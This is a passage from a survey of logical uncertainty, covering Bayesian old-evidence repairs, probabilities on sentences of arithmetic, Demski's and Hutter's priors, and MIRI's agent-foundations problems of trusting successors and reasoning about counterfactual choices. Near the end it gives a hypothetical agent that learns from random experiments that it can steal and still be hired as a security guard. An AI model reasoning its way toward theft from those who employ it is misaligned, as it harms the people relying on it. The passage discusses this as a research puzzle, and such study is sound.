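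Eells then supposes that H entails E through a complicated pattern of *and*, *or* and *not*, which the calculator ignores because it treats H and E as basic. The local language may contain two other sentences, A and B, that visibly have the same pattern. Garber requires certainty that B is true if A is, but he allows doubt about whether H entails E. Anyone who could recognise the pattern in A and B should also recognise it in H and E, so it is hard to see how a proof that H entails E could surprise them.

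Garber has a partial answer, because he distinguishes being certain that "if A then B" is true from being certain that it is true by logic alone. He also notes that the interesting entailments between theories and data are rarely this simple. Einstein needed calculus to get from his equations to Mercury's orbit. That makes Eells's example less typical, but it doesn't help with the unreadable tautologies. Eells concludes that the line between what people must know and what they may doubt should depend on complexity, or that rationality should come in degrees depending on how far along that scale a person gets, but he does not supply the measure of complexity.

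Glymour knew of Garber's idea before his own book appeared. He agreed that the discovery of a connection between theory and evidence was what mattered, but he thought the change in credence was the least interesting part. Scientists who disagree about how probable a theory is can still agree that a calculation supports it, so Glymour wanted an account of the connection itself. In the account he proposed, evidence supports a hypothesis relative to other assumptions. Garber replied that with suitably contrived assumptions, almost any data can support almost any hypothesis in this sense, so that even sociological data can support a law of physics. Garber thinks we need credences again to explain why nobody is impressed by the contrived cases.

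### When should the proof raise the credence?

Richard Jeffrey tried to fill the gap in Garber's argument in the same 1983 volume. His main assumption was that the scientist's confidence in H would not fall if she learned only that H entails either E or its negation, without learning which. The physicist in the table just meets this condition. Her credence that H entails one or the other is 0.60, and her credence that it does so and is also true is 0.12, so learning this would leave her credence in H at 0.12/0.60 = 0.2, its original value. With Garber's constraint and a few routine conditions, Jeffrey's assumption guarantees that a proof that H entails E raises the credence in H.

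To see why, suppose the physicist learns first that H makes a prediction about the shift, and then that the prediction is correct. Jeffrey assumes that the first discovery does not lower her credence in H. The second rules out the cases in which H makes a false prediction. H is false in all of those cases, so her credence in H must go up.

The assumption fails for theories that are already well supported. Suppose a scientist gives H a credence of 0.6 and thinks H is equally likely to entail E and to entail its negation. In half of the cases where H entails one or the other, the prediction is false, so H can be true in at most half of them. Learning that H entails one or the other would therefore lower the credence to 0.5 or less, contrary to the assumption. John Earman and Eells both noticed this restriction.

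A proof can still raise the credence in H in such cases. Eells imagines an investigator who suspects that Einstein's equations have precise consequences for Mercury but doubts that they will match the observations. Suppose, for example, that the credence in H is 0.6, the two entailments have credence 0.1 each, and H has a 0.9 chance of being true if it entails E. Learning only that H makes a prediction lowers the credence in H to 0.09/0.2, or 0.45. Learning that the prediction is correct then raises it to 0.9.

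Jeffrey defended his assumption with the example of Newton, who was encouraged to find that his theory of gravitation implied something about the tides before he knew whether it agreed with them. Sprenger argues that this confuses a reason to work on a theory with a reason to believe it. A theory that makes many precise predictions is worth pursuing, but each prediction is another chance to be wrong. Jeffrey himself gave a case in which even a correct prediction counts against a theory. If a theory of acupuncture implied the right value for the gravitational red shift, the most likely explanation would be that the theory is inconsistent and so implies everything.

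Eells thinks we should not expect a general rule for when a derivation supports a theory. Whether it does depends on what the theory is about and on what else the scientist believes, and nobody expects a general rule for ordinary evidence either.

Sprenger's own repair combines Garber's idea with the credences a scientist would have if E were still in doubt. Suppose H has credence 0.2 before anyone takes E into account, and there is an even chance that H entails E, whether or not H is true. If H is true and entails E, then E is certain. In every other case, E has a 0.3 chance of being true. Taking E into account without knowing whether H entails it gives H a credence of 0.13/0.37, or about 0.35. A proof that H entails E raises this to 0.20/0.44, or about 0.45. The increase now depends on the more familiar judgement that E would have been surprising if H were false, instead of a direct guess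 about how often true theories entail E. But the repair also brings back the problem of saying what the scientist would have believed without E.

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, keep the old evidence E certain and relax the other assumptions. They consider whether the hypothesis H adequately explains E and whether a rival theory does. Suppose the credence in H would be 0.7 if only H explained E, 0.4 if both did, 0.3 if neither did, and 0.1 if only the rival did. A scientist who learns that H explains E, and knows nothing yet about the rival, will have a credence in H between 0.4 and 0.7. If H failed to explain E, that credence would be between 0.1 and 0.3. So learning that H explains E must raise the credence in H, whatever the probability that the rival explains E too.

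These comparisons are easier to accept than Jeffrey's assumption, and they do not require a strict deduction from H to E. The most doubtful one is that H should be at least as credible when both theories explain E as when neither does. If the rival was already more credible for other reasons, and E was the only serious point against it, then learning that both theories explain E could help the rival more and make H less credible.

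Both repairs remain disputed. David Kinney argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2019) that they are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), rejects the whole approach, arguing that ordinary Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution. He had earlier proposed removing E from the background knowledge before judging how much E supports a theory. This works well for a hypothesis about a biased coin, because the hypothesis gives the probability of any series of tosses, whether or not someone has already seen them.

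That is a good explanation of why Mercury's orbit supports general relativity, but it is less useful to a historian, because a logically omniscient reasoner would have learned nothing from Einstein's calculation.

### Small algebras of sentences

In 2004 Haim Gaifman, whose 1964 theory gave probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language, proposed a theory for reasoners with limited resources. He gave such a reasoner a small, finite collection of sentences and their combinations, and required the credences to respect only the logical connections that the reasoner can establish with those resources. The proposal resembles Garber's pocket calculator, but Gaifman applied it directly to statements of arithmetic.

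A reasoner considers two sentences about a particular number n near 10^100, "n is prime" and "n is divisible by 3". It knows that they can't both be true, and gives them credences of 1/230 and 1/3. It then adds up the digits of n and finds that n is not divisible by 3, so its credence that n is prime rises to (1/230)/(2/3), or about 1/153. The reasoner can make this update without knowing whether n is prime, although the answer follows from the same axioms as the divisibility result.

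If someone now mentions divisibility by 7, the reasoner needs a larger collection, with eight combinations of true and false instead of four. It may notice connections it had missed, and its old credences may no longer fit. Gaifman accepted this because he held that a person's probabilities shift with the context in which they reason. But conditioning is a rule for responding to new information about sentences already in the collection, not for adding a new sentence.

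The method is also idealised within each collection, because the credences in all combinations of its sentences must be coherent. Twenty basic sentences have 2^20, or about a million, combinations of truth values. A small collection makes this manageable, but someone has to choose the sentences, and a poor choice can leave out the fact that would have settled the question.

### Coherence without computing the digit

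Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane answered Savage in 2012 using Bruno de Finetti's version of coherence. They argue that it already covers bets on the digits of π, so it doesn't need to be weakened to allow them. De Finetti tested a bettor's prices against a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. For the remote digit, the list can be the values from 0 to 9. A price of 10 cents on each value passes the test, because no set of bets at those prices loses money for all ten values.

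De Finetti also let bettors assign probabilities to as few claims as they liked. Someone who gives probability 0.1 to the digit being 7 and 0.1 to it being 3 need not have a probability for "the digit is odd". If they later assign one, coherence only requires it to be between 0.2 and 1, because the remaining 0.8 could go entirely to even digits or entirely to 1, 5 and 9.

Whether Savage was right that the bettor must compute the digit therefore depends on which list one uses. If the list contains only logical possibilities, it has a single line, and any price other than 0 or 1 is a mistake. De Finetti's defenders can say that the bettor never had that list. Hacking's personal possibilities lead to much the same prices, but he presented them as a change to the theory, whereas Seidenfeld and his co-authors argue that de Finetti's original version already allows such prices.

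The bettor must still reason perfectly about whatever is on the list, and making the list can require mathematics. Suppose someone prices bets on the digit as computed by two different formulas, without knowing that both formulas give π. Their list needs 100 lines, one for each pair of digits, and they may reasonably bet that the two answers differ. Once they learn that the formulas agree, they can cross out 90 lines, but coherence on the old list did not reveal that those lines were impossible. Coherence also allows them to price a bet on 7 at 95 cents for no reason.

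### Agents with a limited number of steps

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, show that even a rule that requires people to accept only the obvious consequences of their beliefs brings back logical omniscience. A long proof consists of short steps, each of them obvious. If a person believes the axioms but not the theorem, then somewhere in the proof they accept what comes before a step but not the step itself. A rule that requires them to accept every obvious step therefore requires them to accept the theorem.

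They conclude that one should describe logical ability by what people could come to believe after at most n steps of reasoning, rather than by what people already believe. Each step applies a rule from a fixed set, such as modus ponens or inferring A from "A and B". Getting from "(A and B) and C" to A takes two steps, both using the second rule, so someone limited to one step cannot reach A.

One approach represents credences using worlds that can be logically impossible. Jaakko Hintikka had proposed such worlds in 1975 to model people who believe the axioms of arithmetic without believing everything that follows from them. An impossible world here is a list of sentences, which may be incomplete or contradict itself. A person's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds that contain it. Suppose a world with weight 0.6 contains "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match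 is off", and another with weight 0.4 contains only "it is not raining". The credence that the match is off starts at 0. One application of modus ponens adds "the match is off" to the first world, and the credence rises to 0.6.

Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A in at most n steps, someone with credence x in A can reach a credence of at least x in B after n steps, and that a person can become certain of any tautology provable in at most n steps. They don't require anyone to have these credences beforehand. This avoids Eells's objection to Garber, since an unreadable tautology takes too many steps. It also credits people with more logical ability than Hacking did.

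But a step can only add sentences to a world, and each world keeps its weight, so reasoning can raise a credence but never lower it. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to "91 is prime", and the rules include enough arithmetic to derive "91 is not prime" from 7 × 13 = 91. After the calculation, they can be certain that 91 is not prime, but their credence in "91 is prime" stays at 0.6 because the same worlds still contain that sentence. Good's rule, though vague, would have reduced it to 0. A further rule could remove a world once someone finds a contradiction in it and divide its weight among the rest, but the framework has no such rule.

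The number of steps is also a crude measure of effort. It treats an easy application of modus ponens and a difficult one as equal, and it leaves out the work of finding the right step among thousands of useless ones. Skipper and Bjerring say they chose it for simplicity and that time or neural activity could replace it.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the framework describes what people can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that people shouldn't make every inference they can, because they would fill their heads with trivialities. They compare reasoning with collecting evidence, and don't think a formal theory has to specify which evidence is worth collecting. That limit is reasonable for a theory of belief, but Savage had asked for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. His bettor can use the framework to determine whether he can work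 out the digit, but not whether the prize is worth the effort.

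## Probabilities for every sentence of arithmetic, 1964 to 2013

Gaifman's 2004 reasoner worked with a few sentences at a time. In 1964 Gaifman had studied the opposite extreme, a single function P that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language. Nobody has to choose which sentences to include, because P already covers Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture and every combination of the two. Jerzy Łoś had put probabilities on sentences in 1955, but later writers use the definition of coherence from Gaifman's 1964 paper.

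### Coherence as a random theory

Yuan lists three conditions for P to be coherent:

- A trivial truth, such as 0 = 0, has probability 1.
- Equivalent sentences have equal probability.
- For any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B).

The second condition is easy to forget. A 2013 paper used three axioms without it, and readers discussing the paper under *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* could not even derive from those axioms that "A and B" is as probable as "B and A".

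A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. By Gaifman's theorem, P is coherent exactly when there is some way of picking a complete theory at random such that, for every sentence A, P(A) is the chance that the theory contains A.

The random theory is built from P by a process that goes through all the sentences in a fixed order. It adds each sentence with a probability equal to the sentence's conditional probability given what is already in the theory, and otherwise adds its negation. Suppose P gives A probability 0.6, B 0.5 and "A and B" 0.4. The process adds A with probability 0.6. If it adds A, it then adds B with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If it adds not-A, it then adds B with probability 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Overall, it adds B with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5, which is the probability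 P gives B.

If P gives probability 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic, every theory in this lottery contains all the theorems, including the correct digits of π. The theories differ only on sentences that the axioms leave open, such as the sentence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove this sentence. So there are structures, called models, in which all the axioms are true and this sentence is false. Such a model contains extra "non-standard" numbers that come after 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary ones, and one of the extra numbers serves as a code for a proof of a contradiction.

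Yuan points out that a coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms and later comes to believe they are consistent can rule out these models by conditioning on that belief. But computing another digit of π does not rule out any models.

### The Gaifman condition

Non-standard numbers also explain why the credence in a general claim may level off below 1 however many checks succeed, as it could for Gödel's claim about π. The remaining weight is on models in which every ordinary number passes the check and some non-standard number fails it. Gaifman's condition rules this out:

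P(every n has F) = the limit, as N grows, of P(0, 1, ..., N all have F)

If the left side is 0.5, the prior credence in N successes must fall towards 0.5 as N grows, so the credence in the general claim given those successes rises towards 0.5/0.5 = 1. The condition does not help if the credence in the general claim starts at 0, since conditioning can't raise it.

Gaifman's condition is an extremely strong demand for pure arithmetic. Peano arithmetic settles every calculation with particular numbers, such as 7 × 13 = 91, so a coherent P that accepts the axioms gives each of these probability 1 or 0. If F can be checked by calculation and all instances of "every n has F" are true, each instance has probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the general claim. If any instance is false, the general claim has probability 0. The same reasoning then applies to sentences with two layers of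 "every" and "some", then three, and so on. P therefore gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, provable or not.

No program could even approximate such a function. For any given program, some formula of arithmetic describes the limit of its guesses, but Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences of arithmetic.

### Why no program can compute a coherent P

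Dropping Gaifman's condition does not make P computable. If a program could compute a coherent P that gives Peano arithmetic probability 1, one could use it to build a complete theory without any randomness.

Go through the sentences in order, and let K be the conjunction of everything kept so far, with P(K) above 0. For the next sentence A, the third condition gives

P(K) = P(K and A) + P(K and not-A)

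Because at least one of the terms on the right is positive, a program that computes both to more and more decimal places will eventually find one that is clearly above 0, and it can then keep A or not-A accordingly. The sentences it keeps can't contradict each other or include the negation of a theorem, because either would give them a joint probability of 0. The program therefore answers yes or no to every sentence of arithmetic, with yes for every theorem and no for every sentence that the axioms refute.

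No such program exists, as also noted in the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*. Given a supposed program D, we can write another program, Q, that uses a standard trick to obtain its own code and then runs D on the sentence "Q prints 0". Q prints 1 if D answers yes and 0 if D answers no. Either way Q finishes, so Peano arithmetic can retrace its run and prove what it prints. The axioms therefore refute the sentence if D answered yes and prove it if D answered no, so D is wrong in both cases.

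So the most one can hope for is a P that is computably approximable, as Solomonoff's predictions are.

### Demski's random theories

Demski, whose 2012 paper rejected the idea of feeding theorems to Solomonoff's prior, proposed a coherent P that can be approached in this way. The method has three steps:

1. Draw a sentence at random from a simple grammar that favours short ones. A variable is a letter with a number attached, for instance, and each digit of the number has probability 1/11, as does stopping. A variable numbered 7 therefore has probability 1/121 and one numbered 77 has 1/1,331.
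2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise throw it away.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it.

In a toy language with just three sentences, A, B and "not both A and B", any two are consistent but all three together are not. Suppose each draw gives A with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. The process keeps the first two different sentences it draws and must then reject the third.

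| Sentences kept | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A, B | 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 |
| A, "not both" | 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 |
| B, "not both" | 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 |

In the first row, for example, A comes first with probability 1/2, and B is then the next new sentence with probability 1/2, which gives 1/4. The other order has probability 1/4 × 2/3, or 1/6. Adding up the rows gives A a probability of 5/6 and each of the two longer sentences 7/12. A and B are both true with probability 5/12, which equals 1 − 7/12, as coherence requires.

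The full process is coherent for much the same reasons. A theorem never contradicts the sentences already kept, so the process keeps it as soon as it is drawn, and an endless series of draws includes every sentence. If the process has kept A, and A implies B, it can never keep not-B, so it eventually keeps B.

No program can carry out step 2, because a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to find. Demski's approximation searches for one for a time t after each draw, and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. To estimate P(A), it runs until either A or not-A turns up, adds one to that sentence's count, increases t and starts a new run from scratch. Both counts start at 1, so after eight runs, six of them ending in A, the estimate is 7/10. As t grows, undetected contradictions become rare and the estimate converges to P(A).

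Demski acknowledged that the prior fails Gaifman's condition. The language has an unlimited supply of spare predicates, so it can express the claim that 0 has some property H, that H passes from each number to the next, that everything with H has F, and that something lacks F. This claim implies that 0, 1, 2 and every later number have F, so confirming that any of them has F can't count against it. If it starts with probability 0.01 and "everything has F" starts with 0.03, checking numbers can never raise the credence in "everything has F" above 0.03/0.04, or 0.75.

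The prior can also mishandle known frequencies, a worry that Paul Christiano raised. If all we know about ten sentences is that exactly nine are true, each should get a probability of 0.9. But if one is much shorter than the rest, the process nearly always settles it first, and because it draws that sentence and its negation about equally often, the sentence gets a probability of about 0.5.

Garrabrant describes a later version, developed with Benja Fallenstein and Demski, that draws random programs and lets each print a list of sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version doesn't predict ordinary data as well as Solomonoff's method does, although the argument is a proof sketch with an admitted gap.

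### Hutter's weighted models

Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther wanted a prior that does satisfy Gaifman's condition. Their construction, presented in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), uses higher-order logic, which allows general claims about properties and functions as well as numbers.

The construction starts from models in which a general claim can fail only if it fails for something the language can name. Hutter and colleagues call these separating models. If the only names for numbers are 0, S0, SS0 and so on, a claim that fails for a non-standard number must also fail for a standard one. The construction lists every sentence that is true in at least one separating model, chooses one such model for each sentence, and gives the ith model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, add up to 1. The probability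 of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

Suppose the ravens are numbered and "every raven is black" is true in models with a total weight of 0.1. Each of the other models contains a non-black raven with some number, so checking the ravens in order eventually eliminates that model. Once the checks have eliminated models with a total weight of 0.8, the credence that every raven is black is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. When they have eliminated 0.899, it is 0.1/0.101, or about 0.99.

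Hutter and colleagues contrast this with a prior that treats each raven's colour as a separate toss of a fair coin. Under that prior, the credence that the next raven is black is still 1/2 after a million black ravens have been observed. The credence that every raven is black starts at 0 and stays there. To avoid this, the prior has to give weight to the general claim itself, not only to claims about individual ravens.

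Their confirmation theorem shows that a prior can become certain, in the limit, of every general claim that is true in some separating model if and only if it satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives positive probability to every sentence true in some separating model. The second requirement can't extend to every consistent sentence. For example, the rival sentence about H in Demski's prior is consistent, but with only the ordinary names for numbers, Gaifman's condition forces its probability to 0.

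The guarantee holds only in the limit. The order of the list is arbitrary, and whichever sentence comes first gets a probability of at least 1/2, so the early credences may be unreasonable. No program can carry out the construction, because it would have to know which sentences have separating models and what else is true in those models. Hutter and colleagues describe a reasoning agent that would use the prior, but they call it "fictitious" and leave open how to approximate it.

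### Sawin and Demski's theorem

Will Sawin and Demski proved at a MIRI research workshop in July 2013 that several of these demands conflict, and MIRI released their report in December 2014. A non-dogmatic reasoner never gives probability 0 to a sentence that the axioms don't refute. As Garrabrant and colleagues state, it follows from the proof that a belief state has no computable approximation if it is non-dogmatic, satisfies Gaifman's condition and is coherent even in a very weak sense. This applies to the distribution of Hutter and colleagues.

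The theorem needs Gaifman's condition only for the simplest general claims, which logicians call Π1 sentences. Goldbach's conjecture is one, since a program can check it for each even number. The trouble comes from Π2 sentences, which are one step more complicated. They have the form "for every m there is an n such that...", followed by something a program can check. An example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every m there is a pair of twin primes above m.

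A short argument shows the conflict. Write P_t(A) for a program's guess about A at stage t, and P(A) for the limit of those guesses. By the method that Gödel used to make sentences refer to themselves, one can construct a sentence G that is equivalent to the following:

For every k, there is a stage t after k at which P_t(G) is below 1/k.

Suppose G is false. Then for some k, the guess P_t(G) is at least 1/k at every stage after k. That is a true Π1 sentence, because one can check it stage by stage, so Gaifman's condition gives it probability 1. It implies not-G, so even a weakly coherent P must give G probability 0. But guesses that never fall below 1/k can't converge to 0, so G must be true. This means that for every k, the guesses about G fall below 1/k at some stage after k. Since they converge, they must converge to 0, so in the limit the reasoner is certain that G is false even though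 it is true.

One of the demands therefore has to be dropped. Hutter and colleagues gave up computable approximation, so nobody can use their ideal even roughly. A program that keeps Gaifman's condition and weak coherence will end up with credence 0 in some true Π2 sentence, and no later conditioning can raise it. Without even weak coherence, a reasoner may be certain of a claim and able to prove that it implies another, yet not believe the second. Demski's prior and the logical inductors of 2016 don't satisfy Gaifman's condition. Dropping that condition looks like the least harmful option. Nobody can finish checking all the even numbers, and a mathematician loses very little if her credence in Goldbach's conjecture can't rise above 0.99. The loss is greater when the cap is as low as the 0.75 in the earlier example, which coherence allows.

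### A probability function that describes itself

Tarski's theorem also limits what a language can express about itself. If a language contained a predicate True that applied to exactly its true sentences, one could construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. Logicians usually respond by discussing the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language. Others allow some sentences to be neither true nor false, but then many ordinary sentences lose their truth value along with the paradoxical ones.

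Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried probabilities instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They added a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences could describe the probabilities of sentences, and asked whether a coherent P could assign the right probabilities to those sentences too.

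No coherent P meets the obvious requirement that P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b if and only if P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(A) lies strictly between a and b". Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the requirement gives "P(G) is less than 1" probability 1, so G also has probability 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then "P(G) is less than 1" also has probability 1, so the requirement implies that P(G) is less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

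Christiano and his co-authors kept only the requirement that if P(A) lies strictly between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(A) lies strictly between a and b". The converse need not hold.

For example, let G be equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.5". If P(G) were above 0.5, P would give probability 1 to "P(G) is more than 0.5", so G would have probability 0. If P(G) were below 0.5, G would have probability 1. Either case is a contradiction, so P(G) must be exactly 0.5. P then gives probability 1 to the sentence that P(G) is between 0.49 and 0.51, and likewise for every narrower interval around 0.5. Each of these intervals contains values on both sides of 0.5, so P can give probability 0.5 to "P(G) is less than 0.5" without contradiction.

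In the original case, where G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1", the solution is P(G) = 1. P then gives probability 1 to a false sentence about itself. The error is infinitely small, because P also gives probability 1 to P(G) being greater than 0.99, 0.9999 and every other fraction below 1. Accepting so small an error seems reasonable, since it avoids the paradox.

The proof that such a P exists assigns to each coherent function the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to every true interval statement about the original function. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some function belongs to its own set, which means it gives probability 1 to every true interval statement about itself, as required. The proof doesn't provide a method of finding this function.

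According to the *Walkthrough*, the function P obeys the interval rule but cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it does, because a contradiction would follow. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth and allows the probability of a troublesome sentence to have no definite value.

### Before the proofs arrive

All of these functions describe beliefs after unlimited thought. The self-describing P is coherent and gives its axioms probability 1, so, like Gaifman's random theories, it leaves no doubt about the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who has to bet on that digit with limited time to think needs to know what to believe before reaching that limit.

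Convergence to a coherent limit hardly restricts those earlier beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that takes a number and prints another. The program cannot print both 0 and 1 on input 7, yet a reasoner could hold credence 1 in each outcome until it has run the program, then switch to the right answers, and still be coherent in the limit. More generally, replacing the first trillion stages of any approximation with arbitrary numbers does not change the limit.

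Demski's approximation is less arbitrary than that. If the proof of a sentence is too long to find in time t, the approximation treats the sentence like one that has no proof, and assigns it a probability based on how well it fits with the other evidence. A general claim would then tend to gain credence as more of its instances were verified, which is how mathematicians treat Goldbach's conjecture. Demski added that making this precise requires further assumptions about how the approximation works.

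In the toy language, the early credences can be badly inconsistent. If the contradiction between A, B and "not both A and B" takes a long time to find, the early runs keep all three sentences, each with a credence close to 1.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a version of the prior that Sam Eisenstat later built to address this difficulty. Because it checks the kept sentences only for contradictions that a truth table would reveal, a program can always complete the check, and a theorem can stay in doubt until someone proves it. Eisenstat also showed how to update the prior on proofs so that the credences converge to a coherent distribution.

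## Beliefs about long computations in AI agents, 2013 to 2016

An AI agent has limited time, so it has to act long before its beliefs reach their final form. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, describe a box that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. An observer who doesn't know what machinery is inside is empirically uncertain about which chute the ball will come out of. An engineer with the complete plans may not know either, because tracing the ball's path would take too long.

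A reply in the online discussion of their report gives the example of a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with fewer than a googol (10^100) symbols, then prints "proof found" or "no proof found". One of these outcomes is logically impossible, but in 2015 a programmer could understand every line of the program without knowing which.

### Programs an agent must judge without running them

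MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes an agent that has to sort some data and can use either quicksort or mergesort. The agent knows that quicksort is usually faster, but not whether it is faster on these data. It could run both and compare their times, but that would mean sorting the data twice.

The agent must also decide which calculations are worth doing. This is Savage's problem of how to account for the effort of thinking, and a program needs a numerical answer to it. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) cites work by Hay and Russell on programs that estimate which simulations will be useful before running them.

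Other agents are also computations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that if two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. It contrasts such agents with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff's prior to choose actions and is larger than any environment it might face. A real agent is a small part of its environment. Even if it knew the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, it might be able to work out only roughly what would happen next, and all of its uncertainty would be logical.

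MIRI wanted a theory of such reasoning before anyone built very capable systems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, draw a comparison with computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could do this, but the description showed what a practical program should approximate.

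### Trusting a successor

An AI that rewrites its own code has to judge the new version before running it. It can't predict everything the new version will do, since a successor it could predict completely would be no more capable than the original. Demski and Garrabrant compare this with planning a drive to a new city, where the driver chooses a route in advance and trusts their future self with the details.

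Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove from certain axioms, and considers installing a successor that uses the same axioms. The agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. An agent that could prove this for every P could therefore prove anything, including 1 = 2. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) summarises the difficulty by saying that mathematical systems can prove only weaker systems sound, so each generation of AI would have to trust less mathematics than the one before.

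Trusting successors without any reason doesn't work either, because an agent that always expects a later version of itself to do a task can put it off forever.

People trust a calculator because of its record, without proof that it is always right. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought an AI could do the same, and expected these logical obstacles to be "non-issues" for a probabilistic reasoner that judges its own reliability by the kind of evidence humans use. Another reviewer expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only when it helps. In notes that Open Philanthropy also published, MIRI's side replied that the systems it has in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do.

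The reviewers' objection is a good argument against requiring a proof of trustworthiness. The agent would still need credences about programs that nobody has run, because it would have to rely on them instead of a proof.

### The doubt that anything new is needed

Many readers of this work asked why ordinary probability wasn't enough. One sceptic in a forum debate reported assigning probabilities to mathematical statements while doing research, without noticing any harm. A defender of the new theories replied with the problem of the bookie who has done a calculation that the agent hasn't, this time to find the third side of a right triangle.

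The sceptic answered that someone who can't do the calculation can still assign sensible probabilities to the possible lengths, and can stop betting with a bookie who keeps winning. The defender agreed with much of this and accepted using numbers for degrees of belief, but said that an agent with limited computing power can't enforce all the laws of probability exactly. Such an agent can avoid Dutch books that are easy to compute, and learn from other Dutch books after losing a limited amount of money.

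The sceptic therefore has a strong case on small problems, where only a few sentences and their obvious connections matter. But if an agent keeps proving theorems and conditioning on them, its credences may swing back and forth forever, according to Demski and Garrabrant.

Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in a sentence A. Let B be a theorem that it hasn't proved, and to which it gives credence 1/2 whether or not A is true. The agent finds a proof of "if A then B". This rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4, so its credence in A falls to (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. A proof of "if not-A then C", where C is another such theorem, brings the credence back to 1/2. Anyone who can find enough theorems like these can move the credence up and down indefinitely, although none of them bears on A.

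This problem doesn't rule out conditioning, because Eisenstat's later prior avoids it. But choosing a prior over mathematical claims takes more care than ordinary probability theory requires.

### If the program chose otherwise

To compare its options, a deterministic agent has to work out what would follow if its own program produced an output that it doesn't actually produce. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own code and the rules of the game, and tries to get as much money as possible. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

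Given enough time to search, this agent takes the $5. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument is as follows:

- Suppose P is provable. The agent then finds the proof and takes the $5.
- The first half of P is true, because the agent gets $5.
- The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true, and the agent does not take the $10.
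- So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms can prove this, and by Löb's theorem they therefore prove P.

No step is a logical mistake. The agent believes that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, and acting on this belief makes the belief true.

Conditional probability fails in a different way. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result conditional on taking it is 0/0. Supposing that a cosmic ray might damage the agent's circuits can keep the probability of taking the $10 slightly above 0. But then the agent considers what would happen if it took the $10 with damaged circuits, and it may expect a disaster.

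Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each option at random, in a way it can't predict. It would soon learn that $10 is more than $5. This works less well when others are trying to predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, but would not hire an agent that steals as a policy. The experiment would therefore wrongly teach the agent that it can steal and still be hired.

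To compare its options, an agent needs sensible beliefs about what would follow from a false statement about its own program, such as that it picks an option it will in fact reject. Logical uncertainty helps because an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own choice can give each option a positive probability. But a positive probability doesn't guarantee that the agent's beliefs conditional on that option are reasonable.

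Soares and Fallenstein suggested extending probability to logically impossible worlds, and asked what such worlds are and what prior to put on them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to this kind of approach in 2026. A chess player may know where a bishop can move and still overlook the move, because they haven't combined what they know. Schwarz argues that explaining this failure requires a model of how agents store and retrieve information, and that impossible worlds only describe the results of that process. This seems right as an account of oversights, but a designer still has to decide what an agent should believe before it has combined everything it knows.

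### Aaronson on what counts as knowing

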